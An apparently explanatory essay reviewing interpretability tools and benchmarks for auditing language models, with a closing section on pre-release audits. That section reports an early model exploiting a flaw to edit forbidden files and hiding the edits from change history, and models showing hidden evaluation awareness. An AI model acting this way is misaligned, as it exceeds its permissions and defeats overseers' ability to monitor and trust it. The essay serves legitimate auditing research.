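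The last row is a reason to be cautious about even these gains. Tree voting uses no language model and no access to the network's internals. A program generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that get all ten cases right, and uses their votes to predict each new case. For models that gave false reasons, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The program has an unfair advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is a tree. Even so, its score shows that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten cases, so RelP may have helped partly by making up for weak reasoning.

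*Pando* includes a proof of how much a tool could help an ideal predictor. Let D be the cases already seen, V any stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the answer beyond what D, V and X already provide. If I were 0.02 nats (a unit of information), accuracy could rise by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If I were zero, the tool would be useless to an ideal predictor, though it might still help a real one by pointing out something it had overlooked.

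### Present in the prompt or used in the decision

The gradient tools were better at identifying which facts mattered than the accuracy figures suggest. For models that gave no reasons, GPT-5.1's rules had an F1 score of 78% for naming the right facts with RelP, compared with 62% with no tool. But knowing that the price matters doesn't reveal the price at which the answer changes. A tree with four facts has 15 decision points, each of which can have its own threshold. On these trees, accuracy was 61% with RelP and 57% without it, where guessing would get about half right.

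To find out why the other tools did so badly, the researchers examined the scores that tools gave to each fact about the cars. They accounted for which fact it was and its value, then measured how much additional variation in the scores was explained by whether the fact was in the model's rule. This explained another 55.5% of the variation for RelP and 19% for the simpler gradient, but no more than 2.3% for the logit lens and the SAE tools. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact it was, because some words scored higher whatever the rule.

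One model's rule was to say yes to any used car. Its active SAE latents included some about an item's condition, which would have been the right clue, but also some about BMWs, model years and car safety. All these subjects were in the prompt, and nothing in the list of latents showed that condition decided the answer. A probe has the same weakness when it detects a property that the model never uses.

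The SAE tool might have done badly because fine-tuning had changed the model that the SAEs were made for. But mixing general-purpose text into the training, to preserve more of the original model, did not significantly help the SAE tool or the logit lens. The task was also easier than a real audit, because every prompt named the ten facts explicitly and the rule used at most four of them. A Claude coding agent spent about 25 hours searching for something better than RelP. It tried 78 variants, including many based on SAEs and attention, and the best improved on RelP by one or two points, which is within the margin of error.

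### Unexpected answers in ordinary conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses no planted rule and introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in models that nobody has specially trained. CHIVE collects 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. An investigator agent, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It then edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in them. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.

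In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function with two inputs, named "max" and "min", that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said they ran from 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

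Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard claims where the change fell in between. The table shows this rule applied to some of the edits to Gemma's prompt.

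| Edit | Errors in 30 answers | Change, in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | – | – |
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 1 | 83 | True |
| Remove the rest of the script | 28 | 7 | False |
| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 22 | 13 | False |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 13 | 43 | Discarded |

The wide gap between the two thresholds guards against chance. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the change can be as large as

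√(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points. A measured change of 30 points could therefore easily come from a real change of 20 or 40.

The investigator also explains each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues base the labels only on what the model did, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The false claims are still hard to reject, since they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing. The researchers removed vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once, and results that an agent could not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

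### Three tools that read activations

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced NLAs in May 2026.

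An NLA compresses an activation into a passage of text instead of a few latents. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, takes an activation h and writes a text z. A second copy, the reconstructor, takes only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance in activations. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA doesn't need a set of questions with known answers.

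This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. The text can still contain false details. For a prompt about a carrot and a rabbit, one NLA wrongly described the context as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

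The NLA text also contains real information. The carrot prompt was the first line of a couplet, and the text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered Claude along the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports results from the hidden-objective game of 2025. An automated auditor without access to the training data found the objective in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA, compared with under 3% with other interpretability tools.

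None of the three tools helped with CHIVE's claims. The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle added | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
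| NLA added | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE added | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE than without them. The tools also didn't improve predictions for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers varied how many calls the predictor could make and how many tokens it could examine. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, which made no difference. These negative results are more believable because members of the team had helped invent activation oracles and NLAs.

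The tools reversed the predictor's verdict on 8 to 16% of claims, usually to "no effect". With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA output didn't mention MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly became more doubtful that the reminder would work.

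In another case, the NLA text made the prediction worse. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a 56% chance that changing this default would matter. The NLA text at that point was about famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading it, the predictor lowered its estimate to 32%, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

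The NLA usually described both the part of the prompt that caused a behaviour and the behaviour itself, but almost never said that one caused the other. The text shown to the predictor stated this connection for only 3 of 479 true claims. SAE latents had the same problem in *Pando*.

### Whether the test is fair to the tools

A critic could object that the tools were only allowed to read activations, while many of the methods that did best at locating facts and circuits change the model and observe the result. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a predictor allowed to edit the prompt would simply run the experiment, and that steering or patching would come close to doing so. The restriction makes sense, but it means the result applies only to tools that read activations. Gradients were not tested, though they were the only white-box tools that helped in *Pando*. They are a natural candidate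 for this task because a gradient estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the prompt.

The transcript might also contain so much of the answer that no tool could add to it. A score of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. To address this, Karvonen and colleagues took a version of the test that let Qwen3-8B reason in writing before it answered, and kept only the claims on which the predictor had been unsure, with a probability between 25% and 75%. The predictor's score without tools fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still didn't help.

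Everything that could cause a behaviour in CHIVE is in the prompt, where a careful reader can see it, unlike a hidden goal from training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the same kinds of tool did better in auditing games. Narrow fine-tuning leaves concepts in the activations that have no connection with the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. An auditor has no such clue when a behaviour comes from two badly chosen variable names in the prompt.

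The strongest objection is that predicting the effect of an edit is a different skill from finding a hidden goal. In CHIVE, the predictor only has to judge a possible cause that someone else has proposed, whereas supporters of NLAs value them mainly for suggesting causes. In the best example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The idea that the user's first language was really Russian appeared repeatedly in the NLA text. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but still paired with replies in the original language.

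Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary even there. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs, described each one to two older Claude models without giving its cause, and asked for their top five guesses at the cause. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty translations among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. For every behaviour, both models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time.

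That is a good argument against crediting the NLA with ideas nobody would otherwise have had, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers knew each cause when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have hinted at it. Someone also had to notice each behaviour before anyone could describe it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for trouble and finding what someone has planted in a model are real uses their test doesn't cover.

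They also concede that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit, because a complete CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars. They argue for the test because its questions have the same form as those people want to use interpretability to answer, but with answers that people can check. There is less reason to trust a tool to find hidden causes if it can't explain an odd answer whose cause is visible.

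Training on the results of past experiments did improve predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behaviour, and it came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score on new claims. A Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so the result need not mean that Qwen had learned to examine itself.

### Audits of models before release

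While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic traced the language switching to faulty training examples. Anthropic could check this finding without the NLA by reading the examples, but outside researchers can't repeat the check without the training data. The NLA also did not discover the problem, since a reply in the wrong language is obvious to anyone who reads it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's pre-release tests, has a long section on white-box analysis. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic used SAE latents to search transcripts from the later stages of training. An automated system flagged transcripts on which latents for concepts such as deception or cheating were in the top 1% of their activity. It then grouped the transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

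Even a perfectly honest model would have a top 1%, so a flag of this kind is not evidence of deception. But it can direct a person to a transcript worth reading, and the transcript shows whether the model did something wrong. Mistaken labels would waste the reader's time without leading to a false conclusion. To find out what the latents added, researchers could compare the bad transcripts found using the latents with those a language model found by reading the text.

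Some of the most widely reported findings are about concealment. The newsletter writer kenhuangus reports that an early version of Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic found that latents related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats these latents as one more reason for concern about such incidents. But the behaviour had already revealed the problem, and kenhuangus describes the white-box analysis as confirming what the behaviour implied.

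The latents could in principle help distinguish a deliberate cover-up from a clumsy workaround, but that depends on what their labels mean. *White-Box Interpretability* lists labels such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A latent with such a label might be active because the model is hiding something, or because the text it is processing is about hiding something.

White-box tools have improved most on behavioural tests in detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and may not mention its suspicion. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that researchers found hidden evaluation awareness in 7.6% of interactions with Mythos Preview. With NLAs, Anthropic found signs of it in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions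 during coding, although Claude did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.

A test that used only Claude's words would have missed all of this. Nobody can confirm the findings directly because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, they have no ground truth for what the model believes. They instead checked whether the measure varied as expected. It was higher for tests than for real conversations, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

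These checks show that the measure isn't pure noise, but they don't show that Claude recognised the tests. An NLA could also produce the phrase "constructed scenario" because the activation contains information that the text is artificial, which a reader might notice from the transcript alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a language model rate how artificial each transcript looks, then test whether those ratings or the NLA's output better predict how Claude's behaviour changes when the scenario becomes more realistic.

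The system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 raise the same difficulty. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these cards also use interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model is thinking about how a grader will score it. They note that the cards mostly hedge about how far to trust the tools.
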